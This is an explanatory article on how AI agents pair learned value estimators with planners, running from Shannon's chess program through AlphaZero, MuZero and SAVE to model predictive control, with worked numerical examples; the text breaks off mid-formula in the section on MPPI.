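# AI agents that separate learned value estimates from planning

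## Values, plans and the two parts of the agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that carry out tasks on a computer are all agents. Many agents choose their actions using two parts, an evaluator and a planner. The evaluator is a learned function that scores a situation, an action or a whole plan in one fast pass. The planner generates possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and compares them before the agent acts. In a chess program, the planner plays out some moves on an internal board, and the evaluator scores the positions where the planner stops.

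Although building only one of the two parts would be simpler, a practical chess program needs both. It looks a little way ahead and then estimates the value of the positions it reaches. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves. A machine that followed every line of play to the end would have to examine $10^{120}$ lines, and at one per microsecond it would take more than $10^{90}$ years to make its first move. A machine with no lookahead would need a stored best move for every position, which would require a dictionary of roughly $10^{43}$ entries.

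In some games, an exact value estimate makes planning almost unnecessary. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. To evaluate a position, write the pile sizes in binary, one under another. If every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100, 101), the middle column holds a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. As Shannon pointed out, a machine with an exact score like this needs to look only one move ahead to play perfectly. Nobody has such a rule for chess, or for harder problems such as driving a car.

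### The decision problem in words and symbols

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. The *state* describes the drone's current situation, such as its position, its battery level and where the users are. An *action* is something the drone can do next, such as hover or fly to the charger. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that measures how good that step was. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, often a neural network that outputs a probability for every action. When a planner uses those probabilities to decide which actions to examine first, they serve as its *prior*.

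A *world model* predicts the next state and the reward after an action. Programmers can write the model by hand, as they do with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it from experience. *Lookahead* means running the world model several steps forward. The *planning horizon* is the number of steps, and a *leaf* is a state where the planner stops and calls the evaluator for a score.

The usual formal version of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, an MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie.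 "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. (Real agents often see less than that. The drone has no direct view of where its users are about to walk.)

The *value* of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

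The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed at $a$. Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum starting from the next state, so the definition folds back on itself. The result is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[\, R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

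The value of a state under a policy is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Taking the maximum over all actions, instead of the average over the policy's actions, gives the state's value under the best possible policy.

This equation also connects the two parts of the agent. Its left side is the number an evaluator returns, and its right side is one step of lookahead, which needs a world model, $T$ and $R$. A planner expands the right side repeatedly, but at some depth it has to stop and put in a number. In the pseudocode of Moerland and colleagues, the search takes this number from the stored solution when it reaches maximum depth.

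Moerland and colleagues distinguish planning from learning by how the solution is stored. Planning builds a local solution, a temporary set of estimates for the few states within reach of the current one, while learning builds a global solution, a permanent set of estimates that covers all states. They also define a model as something that can be queried in any order and any number of times from the same starting point. The physical world doesn't allow this, since a drone that has crashed cannot undo the crash and try the other route.

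Reward and value are easy to confuse, and Bista's drone, hovering over a dense crowd with a low battery, shows why the difference matters. Suppose staying earns 5 now and 5 on the next step, after which the battery dies and the rewards stop. Leaving for the charger earns 0 for two steps and then 5 on each of the six steps that remain. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9.5$ and leaving is worth about 19, so leaving has about twice the value despite its lower immediate reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying is worth 7.5 and leaving about 2.5. Choosing the discount factor therefore means deciding how much weight the drone should give to later rewards.

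Value and policy are also distinct. A policy can be a table that lists an action for each state, without any values. An agent with action values can derive a policy by taking the action with the highest value, but an agent with only state values also needs a world model to predict which state each action leads to.

### A value belongs to a policy

A robot stands at the top of a ramp with a vase. Delivering it earns 10 and breaking it costs 40. A careful policy breaks one vase in a hundred, a careless policy one in four:

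$$V^{\text{careful}} = 0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-40) = 9.5$$
$$V^{\text{careless}} = 0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (-40) = -2.5$$

The ramp and the vase are the same in both lines, but being there is good for the first agent, while the second would have done better to stay in the storeroom. How good a state is therefore depends on which agent is in it.

This causes problems in practice when an agent uses values estimated for a better policy than the one it follows. In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. While it learns, the agent takes a random action one time in ten. The Q-learning algorithm correctly learns the values of the best possible policy, which takes the short path along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off because some of its actions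 are still random. A related algorithm, Sarsa, estimates the values of the policy the agent actually follows, including the random actions. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

The same mismatch arises whenever someone adds a planner to an existing evaluator. The evaluator's values describe the policy that produced its training data, but the planner is meant to make the agent act differently. This is often harmless or even helpful. If the values are exact for the old policy and the world model is correct, picking the action with the best one-step lookahead never makes the agent worse, but both conditions are hard to meet.

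### From written formulas to learned evaluators

The first evaluators were hand-written formulas. Shannon's example for chess counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and then subtracts the other side's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so no other gain can make up for losing it. Shannon called the smaller coefficients a rough estimate and acknowledged that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity."

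Shannon also saw that such a formula misjudges positions in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, though the lead will disappear on the next move. More terms in the formula might fix this, but Shannon thought it better to play the exchange out and score the quiet position at the end. The planner does that by assuming that each side picks its best move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. This rule, called minimax, is to maximise the score on one's own turn and minimise it on the opponent's.

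Unlike a learned value, a hand-written score of this kind, or heuristic, does not predict anything. A score of +3 in Shannon's formula is not tied to any policy, and no set of game results could show that it should have been 2.8. A learned value is a forecast that game results can test. If an evaluator gives 0.7 to a large set of positions and the player wins only half of them, the evaluator is wrong, and training uses the size of the error to correct it.

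Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned from experience how to weigh the features of a position. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of features that might matter, but left it to learn their weights and signs. After 8 to 10 hours of machine playing time, it played better checkers than Samuel did. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* replaced the weighted sum of features with a system of tables and pruned the search so that it could reach much deeper. Play improved greatly, though the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

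In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon also left the choice of features to a neural network. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ states, so the network had to generalize from the positions in its training games to the vast majority it would never encounter. It eventually reached the level of the best human players, and Tesauro found that each extra step of search on top of the network improved its moves but took more time. AlphaGo, which beat elite Go players in 2016, combined a value network and a policy network with tree search (Bista).

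### How an evaluator learns

One way to learn a value is to wait for the end. The agent follows its policy, adds up the discounted reward $G$ that it actually collected after visiting state $s$, and moves its estimate some fraction $\alpha$ of the way there:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\, G - V(s) \,\right]$$

This is Monte Carlo learning. The alternative, temporal-difference learning, doesn't wait. It takes one step, reads the evaluator's own estimate for the next state $s'$, and moves towards that:

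$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\right]$$

The target in temporal-difference learning is the quantity averaged in the Bellman equation, computed from a single sampled step. If a robot predicted a 30-minute trip but estimates after 25 minutes that another 25 remain, it can immediately revise its estimate for the starting point. With Monte Carlo learning, it has to wait until it arrives.

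The two methods can also give different answers from the same data. Suppose a courier robot's log holds eight runs, with a reward of 1 for a delivery. One run starts in the loading bay, passes through the lobby and fails. The other seven start in the lobby, and six of them succeed. Both methods value the lobby at 0.75, because six of its eight visits led to a delivery. Given enough passes over this log, Monte Carlo learning values the loading bay at 0 because the only run from there failed, while temporal-difference learning values it at 0.75 because that run led to the lobby.

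The estimate of 0 fits the log perfectly, but 0.75 is the better forecast if the state contains everything relevant. If the state leaves something out, such as the extra weight of parcels from the loading bay, the single failure may predict more failures, and temporal-difference learning loses that information by averaging. A wrong estimate for one state also distorts the estimates for all the states that lead to it. Temporal-difference learning still tends to learn faster on simple test problems, though nobody has proved that it does so in general.

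With either method, the evaluator can be trusted only for states and actions that the training data cover well, a region called the *support*. A neural network also returns values outside the support, and they look just as reliable as the values inside it.

Plenty of tasks have no reward to add up. There is no natural number for how helpful a paragraph is, but people can say which of two paragraphs they prefer, and a scorer can learn from that. The usual recipe assumes that each answer $x$ has a hidden score $u(x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $x$ to $y$ depends on the gap:

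$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Only differences matter, so scores of 2 and 1 mean the same as scores of 102 and 101, and a high score on its own is no evidence that an answer is good. Engineers call such a scorer a reward model, and since about 2022 reward models have been a central tool for training language models to behave as people want.

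A *verifier* scores the steps or the final answer of a language model for correctness, whereas a value function forecasts the outcome from the current state under a given policy. If every line of a half-written proof is valid but the proof is heading into a dead end, a verifier that checks steps should rate it highly, while a value function should rate it low because the model writing it will rarely finish. If a draft contains an arithmetic slip of a kind that the model usually catches and repairs, the verifier's score should be low and the value fairly high. The two quantities coincide only at the end, when both depend on whether the finished answer is right. People in the field use these names loosely, so it is worth checking which of the two quantities a "verifier" was trained on.

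### A worked disagreement

Suppose the courier robot must get a parcel across a building before an office closes. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, so a value is a probability of success. The evaluator gives option A, the corridor, a value of 0.6 and option B, the courtyard, a value of 0.5. With no planner, the robot takes the corridor.

Suppose the planner now looks two steps ahead. The world model includes today's door schedule, which lists the far door of the corridor as locked. From the corridor, the robot can use the lift or turn back, and the evaluator scores those two leaves at 0.4 and 0.3. The courtyard leads to a loading ramp, scored at 0.7, and a crowded public entrance, scored at 0.2. The planner keeps the better continuation for each route, which gives 0.4 for the corridor (A) and 0.7 for the courtyard (B), so the robot goes through the courtyard.

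B's two numbers can both be right if they describe different policies. Suppose the policy that generated the evaluator's training data chose the ramp 60% of the time and the public entrance otherwise. Its chance of success from the courtyard was then $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, which is the evaluator's score. The planner's 0.7 is the value for a robot that always chooses the ramp.

No such explanation works for A. Any mixture of lift and turning back averages between 0.3 and 0.4, never 0.6, so the numbers violate the Bellman equation and at least one of them must be wrong for today. The wrong one is the first score, 0.6. The evaluator was never given the door schedule. The door is open on most days, and 0.6 is a fair average for those days, but today it is closed.

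The planner contributes facts about this particular afternoon and can work out sequences of steps that may never have appeared in the training data. The evaluator accounts for everything beyond the second step, such as how long people queue for the lift and how slow the ramp gets in the rain. These effects are not written into the world model and are captured only as an average over past runs. The planner's result depends on that average, because 0.4 and 0.7 are the evaluator's outputs for the states two steps ahead, so the plan is not an independent check on the evaluator.

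If the evaluator overrates the ramp by more than 0.3, B's true value is below A's 0.4, and the robot should have taken the corridor instead of the courtyard. Errors in the world model matter less in this case. If the ramp is shut with probability $p$, and the robot then has to fall back on the public entrance, B is worth $0.7(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.7 - 0.5p$. The courtyard is therefore still the better choice as long as $p$ is under 0.6.

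### What "separate" can mean

Researchers describe very different machines as having separate evaluation and planning, and the word covers at least three situations.

In the plainest sense of separation, the parts are different modules. Shannon's minimax procedure calls his formula, but the two are otherwise unrelated, and a programmer could replace either without changing the rest. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines is also separate in this sense, since it puts the world model and the cost estimate in different modules. Researchers can then test the parts one at a time, for example by swapping the evaluator while keeping the planner fixed.

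In other agents, the two parts are outputs of one network. They share all but the last few layers, which split into two branches. One branch produces a value, and the other produces either move probabilities, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero, or predicted next states. An observer can still read the two outputs separately. But if the shared layers don't represent some feature of the situation, such as a locked door, neither output will reflect it, and their agreement is then little evidence that either is right. Retraining one branch may also change the other's output, unless the engineer freezes the shared layers.

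In a loose sense of separation, only the roles are separate. A single language model can write three plans and then grade them under a new prompt. The same weights do both jobs, so "evaluator" describes what the model is doing at that moment, not a component an engineer could remove. The separation is even looser in a network that returns an action in one pass and may or may not have compared possible futures internally. The claim that such a network contains a planner is a hypothesis about its internal workings, and testing it requires experiments on those workings.

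## How tree search uses learned values

Shannon's chess machine would have examined every line of play to a fixed depth. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, divides its search much less evenly. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, using the results so far to choose where to add the next. A single neural network supplies both the values and the prior, which gives a probability for each possible move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72.

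### One move, step by step

Before each real move, the program runs several hundred simulations (800 in AlphaZero's training). For every move in the tree, it stores the prior $P$, the number of visits $n$, and the average value $Q$ of the leaves those visits reached. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor.

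A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$N$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. $Q$ measures how well the move has turned out so far. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. Dividing by $1+n$ shrinks the bonus each time the search tries the move, while $\sqrt{N}$ raises it each time the search tries a different one. As visits accumulate, the bonuses of frequently visited moves fade and the search chooses between them by $Q$.

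The walk ends at a leaf, a position the search has not yet evaluated. The program runs the network once on the leaf, stores the resulting priors for its legal moves, each with $n = 0$ and $Q = 0$, and uses the value $v$ as the leaf's score. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result of the game instead.

The program then goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move's count and including $v$ in its average. It flips the sign of $v$ at every level, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits and keeps the part of the tree below it for the next turn.

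The agent chooses its move by visits rather than by $Q$ because one overrated leaf can give a rarely visited move a high average. A move collects many visits only if its score stays competitive as the search keeps returning to it.

Averaging also departs from Shannon's minimax, which passes the best leaf score up the tree. Suppose four positions are each truly worth 0.5 and the network scores them 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The average is 0.55, but the maximum is 0.8, the least accurate of the four estimates. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that neural networks work well with Monte Carlo tree search because averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel their errors, while minimax carries the biggest ones to the top. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If the network overrates a whole family of similar positions, the average is also too high.

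### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose a position has two moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2, and $c = 1.5$. Values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To keep the arithmetic short, every simulation through A returns 0.3 and every simulation through B returns 0.6, both from the point of view of the player about to move. (In a real search, later simulations go deeper and return different numbers.)

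| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Visits afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 | 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 + 0.57 = 0.87 | 0 + 0.42 = 0.42 | A | 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 + 0.52 = 0.82 | 0 + 0.52 = 0.52 | A | 4, 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 | A | 5, 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 | 0 + 0.67 = 0.67 | A | 6, 0 |
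| 7 | 0.30 + 0.42 = 0.72 | 0 + 0.73 = 0.73 | B | 6, 1 |
| 8 | 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 | B | 6, 2 |

A and B tie on the first simulation because $N = 0$ makes both bonuses zero. The table assumes that the program breaks the tie in favour of the higher prior. The program also chooses A for the next five simulations, because B's prior is a quarter of A's and an untried move is treated as a draw ($Q = 0$). B's bonus keeps growing, however, and on the seventh simulation it narrowly passes A's score. B's first visit raises its average from 0 to 0.6, so its score is well above A's on the eighth simulation.

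If the search stopped here, the program would play A because it has six visits and B has two, even though B's average is twice as high. A longer search would switch the choice to B. How many simulations this takes depends on the priors, $c$ and the gap between the values.

### Narrowing, cutting short and ordering

The networks help the search in three ways, two of which address the size of the game. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, both far more than in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, describes the prior as a way to reduce the breadth of the tree and the value network as a way to reduce its depth.

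The prior narrows the search without formally excluding any move. With $c = 1.5$, an untried move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.04 after 800 simulations. The bonus would take over 200,000 simulations to reach the roughly 0.7 that led the search to select B above, so in practice the move is never tried. During training, AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise so that such moves still have a chance of being tried.

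Other agents narrow the search more bluntly, by discarding actions outright. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent for a strategy game that uses a separate learned component for each job. An action ranker cuts what can be thousands of options to between 5 and 20 for the agent and between 3 and 10 for its opponent, a transition model predicts the results, and a value function scores the leaves two steps ahead. If the ranker discards a good action, searching further will not recover it.

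The leaf value lets the search stop each line early, as in Shannon's program. It also helps with the third job, ordering, which means deciding which branch gets the next simulation. $Q$ is an average of earlier leaf values, so each score the network gives affects where the search looks later. If the network badly underrates the first position after a good move, the search will explore that move too little and be slow to collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. Ordering matters in traditional chess engines too. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot change the result. Alpha-beta can skip far more branches if it examines the best moves first, so Stockfish's programmers wrote special rules for ordering moves.

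The strongest policy network isn't necessarily the best prior for tree search. DeepMind trained one policy network to imitate human experts, then improved a copy of it through self-play. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo played better with the original as its prior. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training optimizes for a single best move. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on the stronger player's games.

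Because the jobs are distinct, engineers can also swap the components that do them. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), a study of an agent that reconfigures electricity grids, compares a search with no learned guidance, one with a learned prior and a hand-written leaf score, and one that uses learned action values in place of that score.

### Why the played-out games disappeared

The "Monte Carlo" in the method's name refers to random sampling. Before AlphaGo, nobody had a good evaluator for Go, so programs scored a leaf by playing the game to the end with quick, partly random moves, which is called a rollout. A single rollout gives little information about a position, but averaging thousands of them was enough for strong amateur play.

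AlphaGo used both kinds of score. Its value for a leaf was

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

where $v$ is the value network's estimate and $z$ is the result of one rollout, +1 or −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a leaf that the network scores at 0.4 and that the rollout loses gets $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.3$.

Rollouts had to be fast, so a small pattern-based policy chose the moves. It predicted the human expert's move 24% of the time and took 2 microseconds to choose a move. The full policy network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time but took 3 milliseconds. A single pass through the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played with the strongest policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

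When DeepMind trained the value network on every position from a set of human games, the network memorised who had won, because neighbouring positions differ by just one stone and share a result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

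In AlphaGo's tests, the version that weighted value-network and rollout scores equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the different strengths of the two scores. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while a rollout gives the exact outcome of a game between weak ones. A rollout can therefore catch a specific sequence of moves that the network misjudges.

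AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts a year later, and AlphaZero didn't use them either. DeepMind wanted a program that needed only the rules, but the rollout policy depended on hand-made Go patterns, which would have been useless for chess. The evaluator had also become much better. A deeper type of network raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

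AlphaGo Zero, which used no rollouts, beat AlphaGo Master, which had almost the same design but kept them, by 89 games to 11. The result shows that a program can reach a higher level without rollouts. It doesn't show that rollouts had become harmful, because Master also used hand-made features and began its training from human games.

### From search back into the networks

The search also produces training data. For each position in a finished self-play game, the program has a record of the share of visits $\pi$ that each move received and of the final result $z$. Training changes the network to reduce this loss:

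$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \text{a penalty on large weights}$$

The first term moves the value $v$ towards the result of the game, and the second moves the prior $p$ towards the visit shares. In the worked example, the search began with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and ended with visit shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so training would shift the prior slightly towards B. The next search of a similar position would then reach B sooner and give it a larger share of the visits. Over millions of games, the network learns to produce in one pass what previously took a search.

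*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns, however, that small searches which mostly repeat the network's first choice can generate many positions but little new information about which moves are good. For example, the eight simulations above moved the target by only 0.05.

Unlike the prior, the value is trained to predict the results of games in which both sides used search, so it estimates how well the searching player will do from each position. This largely removes the mismatch that arises when a planner uses an evaluator trained on a weaker policy. The match is never perfect, because the training games come from slightly older versions of the network. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 games, and a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it was used for self-play. AlphaZero dropped that test and updated one network continuously.

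Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search after 40 days of training, having it play the move with the highest prior probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. With search, the same network reached 5,185, so much of the program's strength still came from search.

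### Learning from values instead of visits

Visit shares are a poor summary of a short search. In the worked example, the search found that B was worth twice as much as A, but the training target still gave A three times as much weight as B. The problem gets worse when most actions are bad, because a short search may spend nearly all its visits on them. Training on those visits then makes the next search more likely to try the same actions again.

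Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, proposed a method called SAVE that keeps the values instead. Its network estimates an action value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action, and the search treats that estimate as if it were the result of one earlier visit:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{Q_\theta(s,a) + \sum_i R_i(s,a)}{n(s,a)}$$

The searched value of an action is the average of the network's estimate and the returns from each simulation that took the action, with the estimate counted as an imaginary first visit. If the network estimates 0.9 and three simulations return 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the searched value is $(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.4$. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the learned prior affects only the exploration bonus, and an untried move starts with $Q = 0$.

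After the search, SAVE stores the searched values of all the actions, including those the agent didn't take. Training combines ordinary Q-learning on real experience with a second loss that pulls the network's estimates towards the searched ones. For this loss, SAVE turns each set of values into proportions with the softmax function, which divides $e^Q$ for each action by the total across all actions. In the worked example, softmax turns the averages of 0.3 and 0.6 into 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, so the target gives more weight to the better move after only eight simulations.

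The second loss also corrects errors that ordinary Q-learning misses. If the network overrates an action but the search reveals the error, the agent takes a different action, so Q-learning never gets the experience that would correct the estimate. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with tasks in which an agent stacks blocks in a physics simulator, choosing from up to tens of thousands of actions at a time. Without the second loss, performance collapsed when they turned the search off. On two of the three tasks, larger searches did worse than smaller ones because they relied on the same bad estimates at their leaves. The full method, trained with 10 simulations per action, did better on all three tasks than the methods it was compared with, including a search that used 1,000 simulations but did not learn from its results.

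Hamrick and colleagues built a game called Tightrope to compare values with visit counts directly. The game is a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each, and a set proportion of the actions end the game at once. With small searches and many fatal actions, an agent modelled on AlphaZero had trouble retaining information about which actions were safe, while SAVE solved most versions. With large searches, both succeeded. Tightrope was designed to expose the weakness of visit counts, so the size of the gap there is weak evidence about other problems. However, an AlphaZero-style agent also failed to earn a positive reward on the harder block-stacking tasks. All the SAVE experiments used a perfect simulator. Visit counts also show how thoroughly the search has tested each action, which values do not.

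### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero needs the exact rules of the game to know which position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, which removes that requirement by learning its own world model and using it for search.

MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a prior and a value, like AlphaZero's network. The search works much as before, except that each node of the tree holds a hidden state instead of a board.

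In training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes its starting point, and runs the model forward through the next five actions the agent took. At each step it compares its predictions with the observed reward, a value target and the visit shares from the search. This is its only training objective, so the hidden state doesn't have to be a picture of the screen or match the true state of the game. If the background colour never affects the score or the choice of action, the model can leave it out. This makes the plan hard for people to check. Lam and colleagues built a tool for finding mistakes in an agent's search tree, but it works only when people can read the states in the tree.

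MuZero also uses search results to train its values more directly than AlphaZero does. An Atari game can run for 30 minutes, which is a long time to wait for a result. MuZero therefore adds up the rewards $u$ from the next $n$ steps and finishes with the value $\nu$ that the search calculated at that point:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Temporal-difference learning can train the evaluator using a value from search in place of the evaluator's own quick estimate. A variant of MuZero called MuZero Reanalyze also searches old games again with the latest network, which gives it better training targets from the same experience. With 200 million frames per game, its median score on 57 Atari games was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent in the comparison.

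For these games, MuZero's search has to add the rewards along a path to the discounted leaf value as it backs up. Atari scores can be any size, but the exploration bonus is computed from probabilities, so MuZero rescales $Q$ to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values in the tree. It checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves a very low prior.

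With more training experience, MuZero achieved a median Atari score of 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best agent, which did not plan. MuZero also matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. These scores measure the whole system, so separate tests with the search switched off are needed to measure how much search helps when the agent chooses an action.

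### Descendants in 2025 and 2026

*Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, calls AlphaZero's design a dominant template for games in which both players can see everything. The design carries over from one game to another, but the learned values do not. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Researchers have also adapted the design to games with hidden information, where the program doesn't know the exact position. *MAPLE* (2026) is one example. An earlier one, AlphaZe\*\*, runs several searches and averages their recommended policies instead of their values.

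Tree search with learned values has also been applied to mathematical proof. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, the state is what remains to be proved, an action is a proof step, and the reward usually comes only when the proof is complete. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the development from earlier proof searches to DeepMind's AlphaProof, which added an AlphaZero-style value network. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper also describes a newer approach that gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean's tools without special training.

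*Aristotle* (2025) presents a prover that searches a tree using a learned value function. A program can't list every possible proof step as it can list chess moves, so a language model acts as the policy and proposes some, and the search requests more as it proceeds. The same model also estimates the value when given a different marker in its prompt. The tree search itself is ordinary code.

Other recent work questions whether training needs a tree at all. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a value network with one step of lookahead. The program played against itself with some random moves mixed in, and the training target for each position was the current network's value for the best available move. They compared this method with their own version of AlphaZero on games including Connect Four and 7-by-7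 Hex. They could measure the error in each learned value exactly for these two games because perfect solvers exist for both.

The simpler method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero with much less computation. This may be partly because AlphaZero's value target is the result of a whole game, which may be decided by a mistake made many moves after the position being evaluated. The simpler program also played competitively against AlphaZero with its full search, while looking only one move ahead itself.

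Tree search was still useful for choosing moves. Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's prior and search but replaced its leaf values with their own, which guided the search better. The same replacement made an existing AlphaZero-style program stronger at Othello and 9-by-9 Go with the same number of simulations. Those larger games have no perfect solver, and the experiments on them are preliminary. Boige and colleagues did not test full-size Go, the game for which DeepMind first used tree search in training.

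## Planning with learned world models

Tree search works through a list of legal moves, but a robot arm has no such list because each motor can apply any torque within its range. A simulated humanoid may have 61 such values to set at every step. Planners for these problems usually propose many sequences of actions, run each through the world model, score each sequence by its predicted results, and use the scores to propose better sequences.

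The agent then executes only the start of the plan, observes the resulting state and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Errors in a learned world model build up with every predicted step, so frequent replanning keeps the agent from relying on the later, less accurate part of any plan.

### Three ways to search

The cross-entropy method, or CEM, starts with a bell curve for each number in the plan. It draws a batch of candidate plans from these curves, ranks them by predicted result and keeps the best few, called the elites. It then refits the curves to the elites, so the next batch clusters around them. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a planner that runs 30 rounds of 300 samples with 10 elites, which comes to 9,000 predicted futures per plan. The agent executes the average of the final elites, but the search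 never scores that average.

Suppose the cross-entropy method (CEM) has to choose a single steering value for a car. In one round it samples −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the predicted returns are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 2. With two elites, CEM averages the two samples with the highest predicted returns, 1 and 2, and centres the next round on 1.5.

Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, keeps all the samples but weights them by their predicted return $G$:

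$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/\lambda}}$$

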